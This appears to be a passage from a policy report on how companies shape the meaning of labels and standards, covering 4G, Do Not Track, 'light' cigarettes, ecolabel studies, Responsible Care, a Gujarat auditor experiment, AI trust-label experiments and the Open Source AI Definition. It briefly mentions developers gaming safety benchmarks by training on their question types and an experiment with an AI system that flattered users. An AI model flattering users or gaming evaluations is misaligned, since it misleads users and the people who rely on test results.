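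The technical requirements for IMT-Advanced did not change, so an engineer buying network equipment could still specify it by name and know what they would get. But people buying phones could no longer tell from "4G" whether a phone used a new kind of network or an improved old one.

There is a decent case for counting LTE as 4G, since it used a new radio design, was much faster than the 3G networks of the time, and is now what most people think of as 4G. Including HSPA+ is much harder to defend. Phone companies may also have learned from the episode that they were free to claim such labels. In late 2018 AT&T started showing "5G E" on phones connected to its 4G network. It agreed to drop the term from its advertising only in 2020, after an appeal panel of the advertising industry's self-regulation system recommended it.

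### Do Not Track

A browser with Do Not Track switched on adds a short signal to each request it sends to a website, indicating that the user doesn't want to be tracked. The signal doesn't block anything, and the companies that receive it decide how to respond, so the setting is only as useful as their shared understanding of "tracking".

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, set up a group in 2011 to define "not tracking". Its members included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy advocates. The advertising companies were willing to stop choosing ads based on a person's browsing but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. The privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop. Either position could be described as "not tracking" on a settings page.

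Microsoft then announced in 2012 that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting didn't express anyone's choice. The objection was reasonable, and it also served the interests of companies that stood to lose a lot of data. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertising industry's text as the basis for the standard. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the group's leading privacy advocates, resigned that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The main US online advertising alliance left in September.

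The W3C group did eventually publish a definition of tracking, though people often say it never agreed on one. It defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. The definition was good, but by then many of the companies it was meant for had walked out, and few websites honoured the signal. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing too little adoption.

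This is a different failure from dilution. The consensus process let each side hold up a text it disliked, and having no standard was more acceptable to the companies than to the advocates. Users were arguably worse off than they would have been with a weak definition, because they could switch on a setting that most websites ignored.

California later gave a similar browser signal, Global Privacy Control, the legal force that the earlier one had lacked. The state's privacy rules require many businesses to treat the signal as a request to stop selling a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honour the signal.

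### "Light" cigarettes

From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine. The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Researchers at the American Tobacco Company had described this puffing pattern in 1936. Health officials supported the testing because they believed lower-tar cigarettes would do less harm. The FTC warned from the start that the machine did not measure what any smoker inhaled.

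The FTC never defined "light". Manufacturers adopted the word themselves, generally for cigarettes that scored no more than about 15 milligrams of tar. One of the cheapest ways to reach a low score was to put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke reaching the testing machine. Smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. They also took bigger and more frequent puffs than the machine did, to get the amount of nicotine they wanted.

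In 2001 the National Cancer Institute reviewed decades of research and found no convincing evidence that the changes in cigarette design had made smokers meaningfully healthier. Many smokers had switched to light brands instead of quitting. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major manufacturers had known for decades how smokers compensated and had still promoted light cigarettes as less harmful. The FTC withdrew its support for the test in 2008. In 2009 Congress banned "light", "mild" and "low" from cigarette marketing, effective June 2010.

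The ban on the word "light" came too late to change what smokers believed about these cigarettes. Tobacco companies replaced the word with colours, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert, two public health researchers, reported in 2014 that 92% of smokers could easily identify their usual brand after the ban and that sales of the former light cigarettes had not changed.

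Competitors did catch one abuse in the early 1980s, when other manufacturers complained about Barclay, a cigarette brand whose filter had unusual air channels that a smoker's lips could easily squash. The FTC agreed that machine tests were understating Barclay's tar. But the complaining companies also sold ventilated cigarettes, so they had no interest in attacking the test as a whole. Competitors have much less reason to report a trick they all depend on than one that only a single company can use.

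### Ownership, scrutiny and measurement

| Term | Who controlled the word | Outside scrutiny | Independent check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Congress and USDA | Strong in 1998, ineffective in 2005 | Accredited certifiers | Rule tightened by 2000; Act loosened in 2005 |
| Forest labels | Each scheme owned its own label | Campaigners, retailers and the rival scheme | Third-party audits, at SFI from 1998 | Both tightened, the FSC more |
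| 4G | Nobody; the ITU controlled only "IMT-Advanced" | Little | Tests of technologies, not of advertising | Stretched to older networks |
| Do Not Track | Nobody | Advocates had seats in the group | None | Defined late and mostly ignored |
| Light | Nobody until the ban | Researchers, decades late | FTC laboratory until 1987, then an industry one | Never officially defined; banned from 2010 |

The three words that nobody owned served buyers worst. An owner can at least sue a company that misuses the word. But ownership also means that lobbyists need to influence only one body, and six words in a spending bill changed the law on organic processing across the United States. A trademark offers weaker protection than a statute. The FSC could stop a company from misusing its logo but couldn't stop the timber industry from designing another one. The Open Source Initiative owns a definition of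 "open source" but not the phrase, much like the ITU with 4G.

Opening the process to outsiders did little on its own. The Do Not Track group worked largely in public, with its critics taking part, and still failed. Outsiders got results when they had some power over the decision-makers. USDA had to respond to the comments it had invited, and Home Depot could refuse to buy a supplier's wood.

Of these labels, "light" on cigarettes gives the strongest reason to doubt that measurement will keep a term from weakening. A government laboratory ran an exact, repeatable test for twenty years, but manufacturers could design cigarettes around the test without influencing the laboratory. AI developers can do something similar with a safety benchmark by training a model on the kinds of questions it contains. Independent testing protects buyers only if the test resembles actual use and someone is ready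 to change it when companies start designing products around it.

### What five cases cannot prove

The five cases don't show how often industry involvement weakens a definition. People remember "light" cigarettes and 4G because something went wrong, and hardly anybody writes the history of a label that kept its intended meaning. If companies had helped to define 200 terms and four had become misleading, anyone looking for examples would find those four.

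The five histories are also too few to separate one cause from another. Unlike "4G", "organic" had a legal owner, but organic shoppers also cared much more about the word than phone buyers did, and organic farmers had a financial stake in a strict definition. Any of these differences could explain why "organic" kept its meaning better. None of the five has a comparison case in which companies stayed out, although the FSC's standard partly serves as one.

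Some of the evidence comes from parties to the dispute. The estimate that 90% of processed organic foods would lose their labelling comes from a trade group that wanted the law changed, and the count of 320,000 calls and letters comes from opponents of the change.

Industry involvement doesn't always weaken a definition, since organic producers fought for a stricter rule and SFI added requirements for years. Keeping companies off the drafting committee isn't enough to protect a word either, because tobacco companies made "light" misleading without having a vote on any standard. Measuring how often definitions weaken, and by how much, would require studies that choose their labels without knowing how each one turned out.

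## Statistical comparisons of labels and standards bodies

Researchers have also compared many labels and standards bodies at once, without selecting them by outcome. Most of these studies find that industry-run schemes have less demanding requirements than others. The gap is moderate and depends on what the researchers count. Two analyses of about fifty farm labels, by overlapping teams, reached opposite conclusions.

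### 189 ecolabels

The largest comparison covers ecolabels, the seals that mark a product as better for the environment. *Institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2017) started with an online directory of 436 labels and narrowed it to the 352 that operated in OECD countries and had contact details. The directory already had complete answers from 87 label managers, and another 102 answered a survey. Of these 189 labels, 117 were sponsored by independent organisations (environmental NGOs and standard-setting organisations), 41 by industry associations and 31 by governments.

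Managers answered yes or no to whether their label had each of seven rules. The table gives the share of labels with each one.

| Rule | Independent | Government | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies must supply specific metrics or performance data | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Sponsor assesses environmental or social impacts | 70% | 71% | 46% |
| Product must improve over time | 62% | 61% | 44% |
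| Third-party audits | 64% | 68% | 49% |
| Third-party certification | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Corrective action reports | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| Public assessment or audit reports | 38% | 36% | 24% |

On average, independent labels had 4.6 of the seven rules, government labels 4.5 and industry labels 3.8. Industry labels were the most likely to collect data but the least likely to use it in demanding ways.

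Four of the seven gaps between independent and industry labels are statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest is the 24-point gap in assessing impacts, but with only 41 industry labels in the sample, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 points. Of the 21 pairwise comparisons Darnall and colleagues made, five passed the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. So the difference is probably real, but sponsorship is only a rough guide to what a label requires. Almost half of the industry labels required third-party audits, and more than a third of the independent ones didn't.

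Darnall and colleagues describe government labels as closer to industry labels than to independent ones. Their percentages support this for only three of the seven rules: performance data, certification and corrective action. On the other four, government labels are closer to the independent ones, and no difference between those two groups is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Industry labels made up about 30% of the eligible population but only 22% of the sample. Darnall and colleagues suspect that managers of weak industry labels were less willing to respond, which would mean the real gap is wider. That is plausible, but the managers were also rating their own labels, and an NGO whose donors expect strictness has as much reason to rate its label generously as a trade association does.

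A bigger problem is that yes-or-no answers don't show how strict a label is. A label that requires appliances to use 1% less energy each year gets the same "yes" as one that requires 20% less. Unlike Judge-Lord and colleagues' comparison of forest standards, the ecolabel survey contains almost no information about strictness.

### About fifty farm labels, twice

Benkeser, Matisoff and colleagues (2018), in *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods*, tried to measure the content of the rules more directly. They scored the strictness of 51 agricultural ecolabels by the number of requirements and how critical each one was. They also estimated the range of public benefits that a product meeting those requirements would provide. Industry labels were less strict and provided fewer public benefits, in line with the larger study.

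Four years later, Daniel Matisoff and Douglas Noonan, who had helped write that analysis, published a book on green labels. Its chapter *Choose Your Own Adventure!* (2022) covers "over 50" agricultural labels and measures strictness in the same way. However, it reports that industry sponsorship was not concentrated among the lax labels with little public benefit, a result it calls surprising. Labels that involved a broader range of stakeholders did put more emphasis on public benefits.

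The two samples are probably identical or nearly identical, so the reversal is more likely due to a fragile result than to different labels. If industry sponsored the same share of farm labels as in the 189-label sample, only about 11 of the 51 would be industry labels. Reclassifying two or three of them, or changing the weight on "critical" requirements, could change the conclusion. Both findings could also be true of the same data, because the 2018 finding came from a statistical analysis of how labels are governed, while the 2022 wording reads more like a description of where the labels sit on a chart.

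Another possible cause of the contrast between the 2022 chapter and the 189-label study is that the larger study mixes product types, which may call for different rules. Suppose 80% of food labels and 40% of electronics labels require outside audits, whoever the sponsor is. If three quarters of NGO labels are for food and three quarters of industry labels are for electronics, then 70% of NGO labels will require audits, compared with 50% of industry labels. This gap is larger than the one Darnall and colleagues found for audits, even though sponsorship has no effect in this example. They acknowledge that rules may vary by product but did not adjust for it. Looking only at farm products removes much of this problem but leaves a much smaller sample.

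The studies also measure different things. Five of the seven rules in the larger study concern reporting and checking, whereas the farm studies scored what producers had to do. An industry association might set many demanding farming requirements but not require an audit, and its label would look strict in the farm studies and weak in the larger one.

The link between stakeholder engagement and public benefits may exist because outsiders push a label towards public benefits, or because founders who already care about public benefits invite outsiders.

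### The rules of standards organisations

Ecolabels are attempts to define a quality that buyers can't see. Most standards bodies in information technology do more mundane work, such as making different companies' equipment work together, but they are also tempted to please the companies that bring them business. Lerner and Tirole's model predicts that the friendlier a body is to sponsors, the fewer concessions it demands from them. Chiao and colleagues tested this prediction on nearly 60 bodies, almost all in electronics, telecommunications and computing.

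They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4, with one point for each of the following:

- it was a special interest group, a narrow club whose members often hold the relevant patents
- all its members were companies
- it approved standards by simple majority rather than by consensus or a supermajority
- it was founded after 1995, the median date, since practitioners thought newer bodies had tilted their rules further towards sponsors

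A second score counted the concessions each body required of sponsors. A body got one point if sponsors had to license their patents on at least "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, another if the licences had to be free, and a third if sponsors had to accept binding dispute resolution.

The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, which is strong for data this crude. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on friendliness to sponsors, while the rest averaged 1.6. None of the bodies with only corporate members required free licences, compared with 24% of the others. The World Wide Web Consortium, which later tried to define "not tracking", was among the few that required them.

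When Chiao and colleagues entered the four elements separately, only two were consistently significant: being a special interest group and having only corporate members. Voting rules were related to concessions in the expected direction, but too weakly to support a conclusion. In this sample, a body's membership predicted the concessions it required better than its voting rules did. The Frontier Model Forum would score at least two out of four on this scale, because it is young and all its members are companies.

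Other results were weaker. Friendliness to sponsors had no significant relationship with rules on disclosing patents. Sponsor-friendly bodies were somewhat more common in mature fields, where standards should be more attractive under the model, but the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The results only partly supported the expectation that the link would be weaker where sponsors have few bodies to choose from. In these less crowded fields, the individual elements were no longer significant, but the overall score remained a clear predictor.

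The study is less informative about dilution than it first appears, because the concessions mostly concern the price of using a patent. A body could let its members charge high royalties and still write a strict technical standard. Cause and effect are also uncertain. Chiao and colleagues treat a body's friendliness to sponsors as given, and accept that if sponsors can't freely choose among bodies, the results are better read as a correlation. Companies with valuable patents may found special interest groups to avoid being asked to give those patents away.

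### Responsible Care

Neither the ecolabel surveys nor the standards-body study tracked what companies did after signing up. The US chemical industry is one of the few where researchers could track this, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987.

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. A company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a production line or using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check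 it, and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members were larger, better known and dirtier than non-members. They worked in dirtier branches of the industry and also polluted more than their peers within each branch.

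Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have made poor performers harder to tell apart from good ones and left campaigners to concentrate on companies outside the programme.

King and Lenox's second method weakens this finding. It compares each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between members and non-members. With this method, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. However, the test depends on the small number of companies that joined or left during the period, so it may have had too little data to detect an effect. They are therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm and more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

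Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, revisited the question with data up to 2001 and a better way of accounting for which companies join. The programme would look more effective than it is if companies that expected to clean up anyway joined, and less effective if companies with hard-to-fix pollution problems did. In an earlier version of the study, they explain their solution with a hypothetical example. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana's pollution. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme isolates the effect of membership, provided that Dow doesn't transfer cleaner technology between its plants. In the published version, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted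 pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year.

The same two economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matches members with similar non-members, puts the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same starting point. Both methods find a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

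This may be because accidents are much more visible than routine emissions. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, so members had a shared interest in preventing one. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its own regulatory institution. If this explanation is right, an industry's own definition of "safe" will be stricter about failures that would embarrass the whole industry than about those only a specialist would notice.

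In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care pointed out that a modernised management system had replaced the original codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Outside certification of the whole programme became mandatory in 2005. Defenders could therefore reply that the evidence above concerns an old version of the programme. However, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants before and after the 2005 change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Experiments on auditors suggest one reason why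 a paid outside check can be ineffective.

The American Chemistry Council's own figures are more favorable. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members, readers can't tell how much of the fall would have happened without the program. During the years King and Lenox studied, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, while members improved more slowly than non-members.

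### Forty multi-stakeholder initiatives

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent a decade studying standard-setting schemes with NGOs and unions on the board, thinks these have failed, as industry-only schemes have. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines forty initiatives that set standards for companies on matters affecting human rights, looking at the scope of the standards, how the initiatives check compliance and what happens to complaints. It concludes, in findings reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, that the initiatives don't hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse, though they can be valuable places for learning and dialogue.

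The review is hard to use as evidence about industry involvement because it covers only multi-stakeholder initiatives. According to MSI Integrity, every initiative had a multi-stakeholder governing body, an international standard that included or affected human rights, and a way to assure the public that members comply. The review leaves out schemes run by industry alone and schemes that exclude companies. It may well be right that the forty initiatives fell short of protecting human rights, but it can't show whether they did better or worse than these alternatives. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a response under the heading "Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast".

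The farm-label finding that broader engagement is associated with more public benefit doesn't contradict MSI Integrity, because a label can carry stronger promises than its rivals and still fail the people it is supposed to protect.

### Which schemes exist, and what their rules achieve

Sponsors don't choose at random which labels to create. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, observes that associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. Comparing an industry code with an NGO label may therefore mean comparing industries as different as chemicals and coffee. The data also omit associations that created no label because they had no hope of a credible one or no need for one.

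Written rules are also a poor measure of results. After Responsible Care adopted third-party certification in 2005, it would have scored higher on a survey like the one by Darnall and colleagues, but Vidovic and colleagues detected no change in emissions.

The 189-label study counts every label once, regardless of how many companies use it, but a lax label can reduce pollution more than a strict one if enough companies adopt it. Suppose a strict label makes its users cut pollution by 40% but attracts only 5% of the market, while a lax one achieves a 5% cut among 60% of the market. The strict label reduces total pollution by 2% and the lax one by 3%. In the early 2000s, the timber industry's scheme had certified about five times as much land in North America as the FSC, so it needed only about a fifth of the improvement per hectare to do as much good.

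This arithmetic counts only improvements that companies would not have made anyway. The effect of a lax label is more likely to be overstated, because more of its users were probably meeting the easier standard already. If four of the five percentage points in the example would have happened without the lax label, its total effect falls from 3% to 0.6%.

Sponsors may also care about uptake for its own sake. Darnall and colleagues note in *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (LSE Business Review, 2018) that people judge government labels by how many firms use them, which gives officials a reason to keep the rules easy. A regulator that wants to announce wide adoption of an AI standard has the same reason.

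For pollution, small cuts at many plants can make up for the lack of large cuts at a few. The argument works less well for a word that buyers rely on. If a modest definition of "red-teamed" got every developer of hiring tools to do at least some testing, job applicants as a group might well be better off. But a firm choosing a tool would learn almost nothing from the word, because every seller would use it.

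## Experiments on auditors and on people who read labels

Mandatory outside certification had no detectable effect on the emissions of Responsible Care's members. One possible reason is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client, so auditors can be lenient even when the definition is strict. Four economists tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing who hired and paid the auditors of polluting factories.

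### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked before the experiment. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state pollution board.

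The system's safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

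The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, a random half of them came under a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
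- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

### What the auditors reported

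| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal.

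Readings can cluster just under a limit without anyone lying. Factories might clean up only as much as the law requires, or industry might have persuaded the regulator to set a limit that most plants could just meet, which would be regulatory capture. Duflo and colleagues considered both explanations. The back-checks count against both, because the true readings were widely scattered and many were far above the limit. Although the law defined a legal emission exactly, the original audits had made that definition nearly meaningless.

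Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. So the result isn't explained by better auditors joining the new system either.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. This is a substantial drop, because even 0.13 standard deviations equals 89% of the legal limit for one common measure of organic waste in water. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance, as could the 2.7-percentage-point rise in the share of readings within the limit.

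The size of the average fall also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11. But they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' records of violations, so the larger figure may well be right.

The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution. This fits the way the pollution board punished violations, which gave those plants the most to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

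### Which of the changes worked

The experiment shows that the package worked but not which parts mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment alone might have failed if the fee had stayed too low to pay for sampling, and with a higher fee alone, auditors might simply have kept the extra money.

Some clues come from outside the randomised comparison. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, though Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative.

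Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the pollution board in 2012 approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking by academic auditors, and put them into practice in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom.

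India's national audit rules of 2025 are less clear about this. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a randomised process will assign projects to auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to be set by later guidelines. The rules ban auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit, but an auditor can obey that ban and still hope to be hired again.

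Proposals for AI audits have a similar gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell. Where clients pay auditors directly, it suggests publishing the terms of the audit. These measures are sensible, and the Gujarat experiment didn't test them. But Gujarat's rotation rule and threat of decertification didn't overcome the incentive to please a paying client, so there is reason to doubt that disclosure alone would.

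### Labels and trust in AI

In Lerner and Tirole's model, buyers can cope with a lenient certifier because they know how lenient it is. Experiments on AI labels give some idea of how much ordinary readers notice.

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues asked 302 people in Switzerland how much they would trust an AI system in situations such as hiring or medical diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real label with 35 criteria, and rated the same system again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, such as music recommendation.

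Everyone in this survey saw the label, so there was no comparison group. Some people may have raised their scores because the second question made it obvious what the researchers were testing.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed this problem by deciding at random who saw a label. In their largest experiment, with 846 people recruited to resemble the UK population, a label raised trust in a fictional system's competence from 4.3 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The effect was about the same for a hiring tool as for a music recommender.

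Other experiments found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, report that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser, and found that certification made almost no difference to their trust in it. They mention a possible explanation from earlier research, that a label helps only when trust starts below a certain level. That doesn't explain everything, because de Almeida and colleagues found that a label had much the same effect for a music recommender as for a hiring tool, even though people already trusted the recommender somewhat more.

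### Strict labels and lax ones

The experiment with the automated adviser comes close to testing whether people value a stricter check. One group read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased. Another read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the adviser would take their investment preferences into account. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the cases someone tested. Trust hardly differed between the groups, although readers who valued rigour should have trusted the adviser with the proof much more. The comparison is imperfect because the certificate and the proof covered different qualities, and some participants may have cared more about bias.

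People do react to how much a label appears to cover. In another experiment, with 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The list raised trust in the system's competence by a further half-point on the seven-point scale. But a lenient certifier could print the same seven principles, so sellers could gain trust by lengthening the list without making any requirement stricter.

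Readers may also misunderstand what a criterion means. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label, and 11 of them thought its definition of "security" matched what they had in mind. Only two thought so about "fair user interaction", which covers matters such as equal treatment and price discrimination. If this holds more widely, a committee could narrow the meaning of "fair" without most readers noticing, because they would not know what the original definition included.

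Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem* reports a British survey in which 37.4% of men and 26.7% of women claimed to recognise a mark that the company had made up. Amtivo sells certification and benefits from worries about fake marks, but the trick question is a reasonable test.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with them. A label that disclosed only that the system was AI had no detectable effect. Labels that described the flattery or its effects made people trust the system slightly less, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

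### Who stands behind the label

When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% an NGO and only 5% a company. These answers don't show whether people check who issued a label when they see one.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal raised trust among people who trusted the institution that issued it. Who issues a seal therefore seems to matter, though people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI with a seal. *Third Party Certification, Sponsorship and Consumers' Ecolabel Use* (Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust, 2016) reports a British survey in which outside certification mattered mainly to shoppers who distrusted a label's sponsor. An industry body with a poor reputation could therefore gain a lot by hiring an outside certifier, even one it chooses and pays itself.

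A trusted label can also hurt products that don't have it. In the UK experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, some people rated a labelled system and an unlabelled one, while others rated two unlabelled systems. The first group trusted the unlabelled system's competence less than the second group did (3.9 compared with 4.2) and was less willing to use it. This complicates the prediction that reputable firms will abandon a label once disreputable firms adopt it. A careful developer might think a label worthless and still keep it, because customers would trust the product less without it.

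### From smokestacks to AI models

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose, paid and monitored the auditors checking compliance with an existing limit, and the label experiments changed what readers saw. None of them randomised who sat on a drafting committee, so they can't show whether companies' involvement weakens the text of a definition. They are more useful for judging whether auditors will apply a sound definition properly, and whether buyers would notice if they didn't.

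The biggest obstacle to applying the Gujarat results to AI is measurement. Auditors and back-checkers sampled the same pollutants at the same point in the factory, with the same technology and usually within a couple of weeks of each other. A large, consistent gap between their readings therefore pointed to false reporting. AI evaluation often has no agreed way to measure results. Two honest teams that red-team the same model may use different attacks, spend different amounts of time and find different flaws. If a second team finds a serious problem that the first missed, the first team may have been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes rules on auditors' independence as prominent in AEF-1, an early set of evaluation standards, but those rules don't establish which of these happened.

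Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire here. If they earned more for matching a second team's results, they would have a reason to run the most predictable tests and leave out an unusual attack that might reveal something new. Such back-checks would work better for the routine parts of an evaluation, such as rerunning a fixed set of questions or confirming that the auditor reported every failed test.

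Another option is to give the auditor a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could similarly have a developer plant a flaw in a copy of a model before sending it to the auditors. This would catch auditors who barely looked or who kept quiet about what they found, but it would not show that they could find flaws nobody had planted.

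Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they could all do roughly the same job. A specialist in biological risks can't easily replace one in cybersecurity, and each new team needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for similarly complex work, such as financial audits. Auditors would then spend less time learning new systems, but they and their clients would have more time to grow close.

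Duflo and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other industries, though they believe the conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors. AI evaluators may be much less likely to invent results than auditors who sold reports for less than the cost of the work. They are more likely to choose easier tests or describe a failure in milder words, and a back-check would have trouble catching either.

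Even honest AI audits might change little without penalties. In the year before the experiment, the pollution board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants, so factory owners knew that a bad report could lead to a serious penalty. A developer that faces no such threat would need some other reason to act on a bad report. Pressure from users may not be enough, since the warnings about flattery did little to change the system's influence on them.

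## The record of the Open Source AI Definition

Drafting records give more direct evidence of how companies influence a definition, and the Open Source AI Definition has an unusually full public record. The Open Source Initiative published its drafts, the names of its working group members and a spreadsheet of their votes. A critic later used that spreadsheet to show that the Initiative had miscounted the votes.

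### Two years of drafting

The Initiative's older definition, which covers software, requires developers to release source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. An AI model has no obvious equivalent to source code. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who wants to change the model may need the parameters, the training code, the data or all three.

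Work on the Open Source AI Definition began in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. By its own account, the Open Source Initiative first planned to finish in 2025. The organisations it consulted thought this was too slow, because companies were already misusing the term and EU regulators might write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024. It also wanted the text to have the support of developers, users and people affected by AI, and to come with examples of existing systems that qualified.

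The demand for existing examples meant that at least one current model had to be able to meet the definition. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, calls this a fundamental compromise that gave more influence to those who would profit from having their systems declared open source. He works at Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity, and thinks the Initiative should have published recommendations and waited perhaps a decade before issuing a definition.

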